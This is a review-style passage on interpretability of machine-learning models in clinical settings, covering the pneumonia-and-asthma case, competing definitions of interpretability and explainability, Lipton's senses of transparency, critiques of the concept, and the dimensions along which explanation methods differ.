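# Interpretability of machine-learning models in clinical settings: definitions, dimensions and methods of assessment

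## Black-box models in the clinic and why accuracy is not enough

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand which facts a machine-learning model relies on and how it turns them into an output. In medicine, the question arises with clinical prediction models, which estimate something a clinician does not yet know about a patient, such as whether a shadow on a scan is cancer or how likely the patient is to die within a month. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on a pocket card, but others contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and even the engineers who built them cannot say why one patient scored higher than another. Clinicians, researchers and lawmakers have asked for models that people can follow, or at least for explanations of those they cannot, but they mean different things by this.

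A clinical machine-learning model is a function that developers fit to the records of past patients. It takes in features, which are individual inputs such as age, a blood lactate value or the brightness of one pixel, and produces a prediction. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from features to prediction, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

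### From a bedside score to a neural network

Doctors have long used models simple enough to calculate in their heads. CRB-65, a score for patients with pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The risk of death rises with the total. A doctor who distrusts a score of 1 can see which item produced it. The doctor can also see what the score leaves out, such as the fact that a 40-year-old patient with no points has just finished chemotherapy.

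A neural network that reads chest X-rays works on a different scale, since even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies about 50,000 features. The network multiplies these by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this in each layer until it produces a single number, such as the probability of pneumonia. Nobody chooses the weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything a radiologist would have a name for. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the data until the outputs come close to the recorded diagnoses.

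Developers test both kinds of model in much the same way, by holding back some patients during training and checking the model's predictions on them afterwards. A model that has merely memorised its training cases will do badly on these new patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) is a typical example. The researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients at such low risk of death that doctors could safely treat them at home. They took the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, fitted eight kinds of model to a random 9,847 of them, and tested the models on the other 4,352.

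Accuracy, the simplest test result, is the share of held-back patients whom the model classifies correctly. It can mislead badly when the outcome is rare. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same records to train a program that writes if-then rules sorting patients into low and high risk. The most accurate set of rules classified about 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it put 422 of the 451 patients who died into the low-risk group. Since roughly nine patients in ten survived, labelling everyone low risk would have been almost as accurate. The project's clinicians wanted a survival rate of about 99% among patients labelled low risk. A set of rules that met this requirement classified only 44.6% of patients correctly, because it labelled so many survivors high risk.

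Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold between low and high risk. But both measures have a deeper problem when developers split a single data set at random. The test patients then come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same machines and habits of care, so the result describes performance only under those conditions.

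Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that when a model moves to a new hospital, the way staff label the data, the patient population and the cameras that take the images can all change. Grote also describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high diagnostic accuracy. Many of these networks relied on text markers on the film, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A model that uses such cues can do well on test images from the same source, but the cues don't show the condition of the lungs and may be absent from another hospital's images.

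### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

People can fail to understand a model for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020), a report from the health-policy charity PHG Foundation, adopts Jenna Burrell's typology of these reasons. The first is deliberate secrecy. If a company sold a four-item score but refused to publish the points, the score would be a black box to every doctor who used it, however simple it was, until the company disclosed them. The second is the user's lack of technical training. The same regression formula may be clear to a statistician and meaningless to a surgeon. The third is the model itself, which even an expert with access to every file can be unable to understand.

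In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and examines the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each with a corresponding kind of opacity.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules by which the whole system turns an input into an output.
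- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Cosmologists lacked it when they relied on two standard software packages for the same calculation; only when they compared the results did they discover coding errors.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual machine and the actual data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the code will show it. Faults in the input data belong here too, such as arrest records that reflect whom the police tend to arrest.

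A person can have one of these without the others, as Creel's discussion of neural networks shows. Given the weights and an image, someone patient enough could trace every calculation in a small network but still not know why it classified the image correctly, or how much each artificial neuron contributed. That person would lack functional transparency. Grote thinks functional and run opacity matter most in medicine, and uses "run opacity" to mean not knowing how the model arrived at its output in a single case.

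Even a neural network that is tiny by present standards can be hard to interpret. The one in the 1997 pneumonia study had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues still considered it a weakness that it was hard to see what the trained network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked. Another model in the same study used nine variables and ten fitted numbers, few enough for the team to start converting it into a paper form.

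### The pneumonia and asthma case

The best-known cautionary tale in the field concerns what such a network might have learned. It comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but the rule at the centre of the tale does not appear in the team's papers of 1995 and 1997.

In the 1990s, one of the methods on trial, a program that wrote if-then rules, produced a rule from one of the pneumonia data sets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Any doctor would expect the reverse, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records contained outcomes after treatment, but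 the doctor in the emergency department needed to know the risk before treatment, particularly the risk of sending the patient home.

Cooper and colleagues had recognized the general danger. Their data covered only hospital inpatients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home, and they stated this assumption explicitly. It fails for patients with asthma. Better data could not be obtained, because the ideal study would have randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, and some severely ill people would have gone home and died.

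The test set could not have exposed the error either. The patients with asthma in the test set had also gone to intensive care and tended to survive, so low-risk predictions matched their outcomes, and correcting the model would, if anything, have lowered its measured accuracy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that acting on such a model would undo the pattern it had learned, because patients with asthma would no longer do so well once triage staff gave them less aggressive care.

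The neural networks were the most accurate models and strong candidates for a clinical trial, but the team decided against them. If the rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, but the team could have retrained them without the asthma patients, deleted the feature, or relabeled those patients as high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team was more worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially vigorous treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Nobody could inspect the networks to check for such patterns. The team instead went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight from negative to zero or to positive.

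This caution meant accepting lower accuracy. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures come from a second, smaller data set, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. It held 2,287 patients, 1,601 for training and 686 for testing, and the predicted outcome included severe complications and emergency admission to intensive care as well as death. The 0.86 came from the best-performing model, which averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each.

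The team gave up some accuracy by leaving the networks out, but probably much less than that gap suggests. The if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, which was not statistically significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training cases and then got worse with more, which the team thought might be because of how it selected variables. On the larger data set of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

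In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger data set, using the same 46 features and split between training and test patients. They fitted an additive model, which has a separate risk graph for each feature and adds up the values from the graphs. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. The old pattern was immediately visible in the asthma graph, where having asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete or redraw that graph without changing the rest of the model.

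In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. The researchers again suspected that the cause was earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led them to find that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Rates in this range had apparently been treated as normal and entered as zero, along with rates that nobody had measured.

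In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on the test set, would not be safe to use on real patients unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. The pneumonia case supports part of this sweeping conclusion, because a reader could detect a dangerous error that a conventional test could not. It is weaker evidence that reading is enough. The team of the 1990s had readable models and still did not recognise the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Asthma stood out because every doctor knows it is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. The graph could show that the model treated asthma as protective, but explaining why required knowledge of how hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

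### An incomplete statement of the problem

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need to understand a model when its developers have formalised the problem incompletely. Training requires a precise target, such as "predict death in hospital". A good score would be enough if the target captured everything people cared about, but often it does not. For example, a system may aim to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Safety can be incompletely specified because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and fairness because people may find it too abstract to write down in full. They also include scientific research, where nobody can fully specify what would count as knowledge, and conflicts between goals such as privacy and predictive quality,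 where nobody knows the exact trade-off. An explanation is one way to make the effects of these gaps visible, so that a person can judge what the formal target left out.

Lipton reaches a similar view by considering how models are evaluated. Standard metrics need only the predictions and the true answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must care about something that the predictions and answers do not contain.

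Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate uncertainty with an estimate of a missile's position from several sensors. The estimate may be rough, but engineers can calculate how rough and allow for it. A small data set or a poor instrument creates a similar measurable spread. Incompleteness instead produces a bias of unknown size, because the problem as stated omits the quantity that would reveal it.

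The pneumonia models suffered from incompleteness, which more data of the same kind would not have fixed. Cooper and colleagues found in 1997 that their neural network's error rate hardly improved beyond about 3,000 training cases. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would have shown more precisely that asthma patients who go to intensive care tend to survive, but the doctor needed to know what happens to those who do not go.

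The argument also implies that many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which produce their outputs without human intervention. They exempt a system if a bad result has no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Ad servers meet the first condition, but collision avoidance can meet only the second, because an error can kill hundreds of people. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s met neither, since a wrong answer could send a patient home to die and no doctor had yet used their advice to decide where to treat anyone.

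## What interpretability, explainability and intelligibility mean

Researchers have proposed many conflicting definitions of interpretability and its near-synonyms. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 systematic review of 85 papers that set out to define explainability. The review found no agreement on what an explanation is or what properties explanations have. As a result, a hospital that asks suppliers for "an explainable model" might receive a one-page formula from one and a neural network that highlights parts of a scan from another, and each supplier could cite a published definition in support.

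The definitions differ most in whether interpretability is a property of the model, of an explanation that comes with the model, or of the relation between either of these and a particular reader.

### Properties of models, explanations and readers

Intelligibility, as Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and their co-authors used the word in 2012, is a property of the model. Lipton matches it with the idea that every part of a model, including each input, fitted parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. The additive pneumonia model of 2015, which has a separate graph for each feature, is an example. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, note that "intelligibility" sometimes means how well a person can predict how a change in the system will affect its output.

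Cynthia Rudin also treats interpretability as a property of the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she separates interpretable models, which people can read directly, from black boxes that come with an explanation, and she argues against relying on the latter when the stakes are high. She adds that an "explanation" in this field describes how a model works, not how the world works, so explaining why a network gives patients with asthma a low risk score does not explain asthma itself. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar split across the field. Supporters of the intrinsic paradigm believe that people can explain only models designed to be explained, while supporters of the post-hoc paradigm believe that people can explain black boxes too.

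Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, do not accept such a sharp division. They place all models on a gradient, with no clear threshold between black boxes and the rest. On their account, even a simple regression needs an explanation, though one that is easier to write. They divide every explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is objective information from the model, such as its weights. Interpretation is the meaning that a person attaches to the evidence. This distinction is useful because it helps identify a common kind of error, in which the reader misinterprets correct numbers.

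Doshi-Velez and Kim gave one of the most widely used definitions of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The machine-learning system has this ability, but only in relation to a human reader. They conceded that nobody has a formal definition of explanation, and they did not define "understandable" either. They hoped that experiments would fill the gap. They imagined a large grid with real tasks as its rows, explanation methods as its columns and people's performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a very small decision tree helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the grid could reveal which underlying factors make an explanation work. Filling the grid would be expensive because each cell needs its own study in a real application.

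Tim Miller, a computer scientist who draws on philosophy and psychology, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. The same prediction can therefore be interpretable to one observer and not to another. Miller uses "explainability" as a synonym and, as Rizzo and colleagues report, concentrates on explanations that answer a why-question. He took the definition from Biran and Cotton, but Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) report in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* that Biran and Cotton reserve "interpretability" for an understanding of a model's internal operations. Under that usage, a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable.

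Murdoch and colleagues treat interpretability as something closer to an activity. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote their definition as the "extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model" about relationships that the data contain or the model has learned. This covers more than how a model works. It would include, for example, using a pneumonia model to discover that hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, which is a fact about the hospitals. Beisbart and Räz contrast this definition with that of Gilpin and colleagues, who require a description of the system's internals that humans can understand.

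Andreas Holzinger, who works on medical AI, introduced the word "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding in a particular context of use. It also covers how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily the explanation does so. The term adapts the idea of usability from software design. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues list it among the terms that concern explaining results to end users, rather than computing the connection between inputs and outputs.

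### Explainability as interpretability plus fidelity

The definitions so far leave out something that matters a great deal in a clinic, which is whether the explanation is true. A clear and convincing account of a model can simply be wrong. Markus and colleagues therefore make explainability the broader term and build it from two parts: interpretability, which is how well people can understand an explanation, and fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes the model. Other researchers call fidelity faithfulness. Each part has two conditions:

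- Clarity: the explanation gives a single rationale, which is similar for similar cases.
- Parsimony: the explanation is compact and not too complex.
- Completeness: the explanation contains enough information to compute the model's output for a given input.
- Soundness: the explanation is correct, meaning true to the model.

An explanation is interpretable if it is clear and parsimonious, and faithful if it is complete and sound. An AI system is explainable if its predictive model is interpretable, or if a model that is not interpretable comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is perfectly faithful by design.

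Markus and colleagues chose these conditions to replace "understandable" with factors that researchers can examine separately. They also acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness depends on the reader's expertise, preferences and reasons for wanting it. This is in tension with the four conditions, none of which mentions a reader.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, define explainability relative to an audience. A model is explainable if someone can create a good explanation of it. A good explanation is an accurate expression of the model, in language its audience understands, that helps to achieve a stated purpose. "Language" includes charts and formulas. The researchers apply this definition to EuroSCORE II, a model that predicts the risk of heart surgery. It typically makes sense to trained clinicians, but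 many patients could not follow it without a doctor's help, so a claim that it is explainable is incomplete unless it names the audience. The researchers acknowledge that, under this approach, there may be no common scale for comparing all models.

Standards bodies do not agree on what these terms mean. The international standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) repeats this definition. Such an explanation should answer "why?" without arguing that the system took the best course. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms underlying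 a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended function. NIST therefore uses "explainability" for an answer to "how?" and "interpretability" for an answer to "why?", which ISO calls explainability.

A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), organises the subject around the needs of users, developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by a system's outputs, and lists separate objectives for each group. It counts both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components as approaches to explainability, whereas Rudin's terminology separates the two.

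### Three senses of transparency

Lipton examined which properties researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. He sorted them into two broad families: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He divided transparency into three senses, which apply to the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

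Simulatability applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's fitted numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that Lipton thinks the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. A bigger difficulty is that a large model may need little work for each prediction. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points, too many to hold in mind, but a nurse could place any patient by answering only ten questions. Whether the tree counts as simulatable may therefore depend on whether someone wants to check one prediction or approve the whole model.

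Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns that even meaningful parts can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the sign of the weight for vaccination can depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, the weight could be positive because people vulnerable to flu are more likely to get the vaccine, and a reader who looked only at the weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

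Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on new data. This gives some reassurance to a hospital that plans to refit its model automatically as new records arrive. Lipton (2016) saw no comparable guarantee for the training of deep neural networks. Algorithmic transparency does not, however, explain why a particular patient received a high score.

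A model can become more interpretable in one sense and less interpretable in another. Linear models often need heavily engineered features, such as statistical summaries of a patient's readings over time, to perform as well as neural networks, which can use the readings almost as they are. Lipton cites his own study, in which linear models approached a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than a very deep tree.

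Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model's predictions without explaining its mechanism. A separate method may describe a prediction in words, mark the influential parts of an image or show similar past cases. A doctor might learn that a network labelled a tumour malignant because it resembled certain others in the training data. Such explanations can be useful, and developers can provide them without making the model less accurate. However, a method designed to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but false explanations. Lipton compares this with admissions officers who credit applicants with "leadership" or "originality" when these words disguise racial or gender discrimination.

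### Five test cases

To show how these definitions differ, the table applies Lipton's four notions and the definition from Markus and colleagues to the same five cases. Lipton comments on long rule lists, anonymous features and human reasoning, and the remaining classifications follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent | Post-hoc interpretable | Explainable, as Markus and colleagues define it |
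|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-item bedside score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a simple regression supplied the points | Not needed | Yes |
| List of several thousand rules | Not as a whole, though perhaps for one patient | Yes, if each rule is readable | Depends on the training procedure | Only with an added explanation | No, because it is too long |
| Linear model on anonymised features | Yes, if it has few features | No | Yes | Only with an added explanation | Yes, on a literal reading |
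| Neural network with a heat map | No | No | No | Yes | No, because the map is incomplete |
| Physician who gives reasons for a diagnosis | No | No | No | Yes | Unknown, because nobody can check the reasons against the thinking |

Only the bedside score does well in every sense, assuming the reader knows what its items mean. The rule list is decomposable but not simulatable, because any doctor could understand a rule such as "if the patient is over 80 and takes more than 30 breaths a minute, predict high risk", but nobody could keep thousands of them in mind. Suppose a hospital hides the names of the linear model's features to protect privacy, labelling them V1 to V12. A doctor with a calculator could still reproduce every prediction without knowing whether V7 was a lactate value or a postcode, so the model would be simulatable but not decomposable. Which of the two is more interpretable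 therefore depends on the sense chosen.

The linear model also exposes a gap in the definition from Markus and colleagues. Its formula meets all four conditions: it is compact, treats similar patients similarly, contains everything needed to compute the output and describes the model perfectly. Yet it gives a clinician no medical information. Markus and colleagues could reply that their terms depend on the user, but then the definition relies on the user to settle what the four conditions were supposed to settle.

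The heat map fails the completeness condition, because two scans could have the same bright patch but different scores, and nobody could calculate either score from the patch. The ISO definition requires only the important factors, so a heat map could satisfy it by accurately marking the regions that influenced the network. Merry and colleagues discuss a related case, the Lymph Node Assistant (LYNA), a neural network that highlights possible cancer spread in very large microscope images. They accept the highlighted areas as accurate representations for an audience of pathologists, but find that the published research leaves the purpose unclear. If the purpose is to find cancer, a randomised trial of the tool in use could test it. If the purpose is to learn which features lead the network to classify tissue as cancerous, researchers would need to check whether the highlights lead to new hypotheses.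 A highlight showing where the network detected cancer is part of its output and does not by itself give a reason for it.

Physicians are the most difficult case for a definition of interpretability. Lipton points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Doctors regularly explain their diagnoses, and people sometimes cite this as proof that human decision-makers are interpretable, but how a doctor reaches a diagnosis may differ from how the doctor later explains it. Human interpretability is therefore post-hoc at best. A definition strict enough to exclude the neural network with its heat map will tend to exclude the doctor as well. Loosening it to accept the doctor's reasons, without checking whether they drove the diagnosis, would also admit a network that comes with a plausible explanation.

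### The case against the concept

These conflicts have led some writers to doubt that interpretability is a single thing worth pursuing. Lipton begins with a dilemma. Papers claim that models are interpretable without defining the term, so either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has managed to write down, or the term is ill-defined. His argument for the second possibility runs as follows:

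1. Researchers want interpretability for different reasons. They may want to trust a model, find causes, judge whether the model will work in new settings, inform a human decision or check for fairness.
2. The properties that they call interpretability also differ, from simulatability to post-hoc explanation.
3. A model can have one of these properties and lack another.
4. The bare statement that a model is interpretable therefore has no definite meaning.

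The first premise holds even within a single motive, trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling comfortable with a model, understanding may create that feeling without serving any other purpose. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does no extra harm if the model fails only where doctors also fail, but a model that fails on cases doctors find easy needs supervision. Lipton would keep the concept of interpretability, but he asks researchers to say which sense of it they mean, to demonstrate transparency directly, and to give post-hoc explanations a clear objective and evidence that they meet it. The five cases support him, since almost every disagreement in the table disappears once the speaker names a sense.

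The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem" at all. Her argument has four main premises:

1. "Interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a small number of rules, captures it.
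3. In many cases people want interpretability only as a means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination.
4. People can pursue these ends in ways that do not involve interpreting the algorithm.

She concludes that the focus on interpretability narrows the search for solutions because it treats one possible solution as the problem. She argues that people should, where possible, directly discuss the goals interpretability is meant to serve. For example, a hospital concerned about discrimination could compare a model's error rates across ethnic groups without examining its weights.

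The first premise is partly about what the reader should understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, lists the prediction, the internal workings that produced it and the justification for it. Krishnan argues that a causal account of a neural network does not readily translate into a justification. Someone who asks a person for the reasons behind an answer does not want a description of that person's neurons firing. The physician who cites fever and a crackling sound in one lung gives grounds that support a diagnosis of pneumonia whoever makes it, even if those grounds did not cause the physician's belief. A heat map, if accurate, shows a cause of the prediction but gives no grounds for it. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

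### Philosophers' replies

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling, but deny that it is a reason to stop defining interpretability. They blame the confusion on a failure to distinguish between explanation, understanding and interpretation.

Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to neural networks. In the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim published in 1948, explaining an event means deducing a description of it from general laws and particular facts. In the other three, it means citing statistical laws that make the event probable, tracing the causal processes that led to it, or describing the parts and activities of a mechanism. Under all four accounts, an explanation still counts as one when it becomes more complex. For example, a deduction can have a million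 premises.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in testing it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories. To explain one of its classifications by deduction, someone would list every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows logically from that list. No radiologist could make sense of the list, but on this account it still explains the classification. Understanding requires something more than an explanation, such as a psychological grasp of it, which varies from person to person and which complexity can prevent. Erasmus and colleagues therefore reject the popular idea that accurate models are less explainable. They see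 any trade-off as one between accuracy and understandability.

On this theory, interpretation starts with an explanation that somebody finds hard to understand and produces one that is easier. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation. Sometimes this takes only a substitution, as when an explanation mentions a variable "v" and an investigator discovers that v stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray. Sometimes the new explanation covers only one patient. In other cases it replaces the network with a simpler function that approximates it. If f is the network and g the simpler function, one measure of the approximation's error is the squared difference between f(x) and g(x), added up over all inputs x. The smaller the total, the better the reason to think that understanding g will help someone understand f.

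Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explainability and interpretability stipulative. They argue that computer scientists would not be working so hard to produce explanations of neural networks if these were so easy to come by. Those scientists usually want to understand a model and its behaviour, not to clarify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. They suggest this may be "objectual" understanding, a grasp of a whole subject that includes answers to several types of question.

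Their criticism of the terminology is fair, since few clinicians would accept a list of weights as an explanation. Krishnan's first premise also applies to the theory of Erasmus and colleagues, because "more understandable" still contains the word that nobody has defined. But the "more" is an advantage, because researchers can test whether radiologists predict a network's errors better with one explanation than with another without setting a threshold for understanding. The result will hold for those radiologists and that task.

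Using simple models does not settle what interpretability means. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) notes that philosophers have mostly discussed why black boxes are not interpretable, and examines what makes simple models interpretable. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes to distinguish types of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. In the asthma case, for example, people used facts about the training data to explain a pattern in the fitted model.

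The replies to Krishnan's third and fourth premises concern the value of interpretability. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself. Even as a means, they suggest, it may resemble money, which is worth having before deciding what to buy because it serves many purposes. The analogy works only if a single kind of interpretability serves many purposes, and the five cases give reason to doubt this. A doctor could use the anonymised linear model to check a calculation but not to justify a treatment to a patient. Grote's account fits better with Krishnan's advice. He considers opacity in medical models a problem only insofar as it may undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond its original setting or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

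Discussion of ends can only partly replace discussion of interpretability. Krishnan's proposal works well for ends that people can state and measure, such as equal error rates, but less well for safety. The pneumonia team of the 1990s worried most about dangers that nobody had thought of, which it therefore could not have tested for.

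## The dimensions along which explanations differ

A hospital that knows why it wants an interpretable model still has to choose a kind of explanation. Explanations of the same prediction can differ in where they come from, how much of the model they cover, what form they take and who they suit. Surveys classify explanation methods by differences like these, but agree on some much more than on others.

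### Origin, scope and dependence on the model

An explanation can be built into a model, like the risk graphs of the additive pneumonia model, or post-hoc, like most heat maps over chest X-rays. Surveys call this difference the stage, and use "intrinsic" or "ante-hoc" for built-in explanations.

Explanations also differ in scope. Suppose a model warns during an operation that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. A local explanation gives the reasons for this warning, and a global one shows which features drive such warnings across all patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review from August 2026, describes local explanations as the most important in practice because anaesthetists treat individuals. It presents global ones as a way to check the model, since reliance on features that contradict known physiology suggests a problem. The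 asthma graph served as this kind of check on the pneumonia model.

Some methods work on only one type of model. A saliency map based on gradients, which measure how the output changes as each pixel changes, needs access to a neural network's internals. A model-agnostic method only feeds in altered inputs and records the outputs. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a hospital could therefore use such a method on a vendor's product without seeing the code. They treat stage, scope and model dependence as independent, but find that most methods in pathology are post-hoc, local and specific to one type of model.

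### Form

The same model can give rise to explanations in very different forms:

- An attribution gives each feature a number. In a heart-disease model that Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use as a demonstration, one patient's type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, while the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14.
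- A rule states conditions and a result, like the if-then rules in the pneumonia project.
- An example shows a similar past patient, or a typical case of the predicted disease.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the prediction. A diabetes model's user might learn that a different insulin level would have brought the risk score to 0.51.
- A concept explanation refers to something that experts already recognise, such as the sieve-like glands that pathologists associate with high-grade prostate cancer.
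- A text explanation gives reasons in sentences, for instance in a draft pathology report.

The form of an explanation limits what a reader can learn from it. A March 2026 review of medical imaging, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, notes that attribution methods locate the influential parts of an image without showing which properties of those parts mattered. If an attribution map highlights a mole, a dermatologist cannot tell from the map whether the mole's colour or its shape raised the score.

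### Audience, purpose and time

The audience affects how much detail is useful. A developer of a prostate-cancer model may need to know that the network responds to the edges of the slide, while a pathologist needs to know whether the marked glands support the suggested grade. Experts do not always want the shortest explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) suggests that specialists may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one.

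Markus and colleagues distinguish three purposes of explanations in healthcare: checking whether a model has other desirable properties, managing social interaction (such as justifying a decision to a patient), and discovering something new. A single method, such as LIME, can serve more than one purpose. They cite one study that used LIME to check whether a model for diagnosing early puberty relied on the hormones doctors consider important, and another that used it to look for genotypes that raise or lower the risk of autism. The explanation must meet a higher standard in the second use, because an association the model has learned may not be a cause of disease.

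The time available to understand an explanation depends on the setting. A doctor responding to an alarm that predicts cardiac arrest within minutes has a few seconds to read the reasons, while a committee deciding whether to buy the same model can study its behaviour for weeks. Guidotti and colleagues listed available time as a dimension in 2018, but found no work in their survey that measured how long people took to understand an explanation. Researchers instead counted rules or measured the depth of a decision tree. These measures can mislead because a reader may need only a small part of a large model to follow one prediction.

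### How the surveys divided the field

Guidotti and colleagues organised their survey around the problem that a researcher wants to solve. They write *b* for the black box and *c* for a model that people can comprehend, and separate four problems:

- Model explanation: find a *c* that imitates *b* for every patient, such as a decision tree that reproduces a pneumonia network's risk labels.
- Outcome explanation: give the reasons for *b*'s prediction in one case, so that *c* needs to imitate *b* only there.
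- Inspection: display some aspect of *b*'s behaviour, such as a curve of predicted risk against age, without building an imitation.
- Transparent box design: train a comprehensible *c* directly on the data, with no black box to explain.

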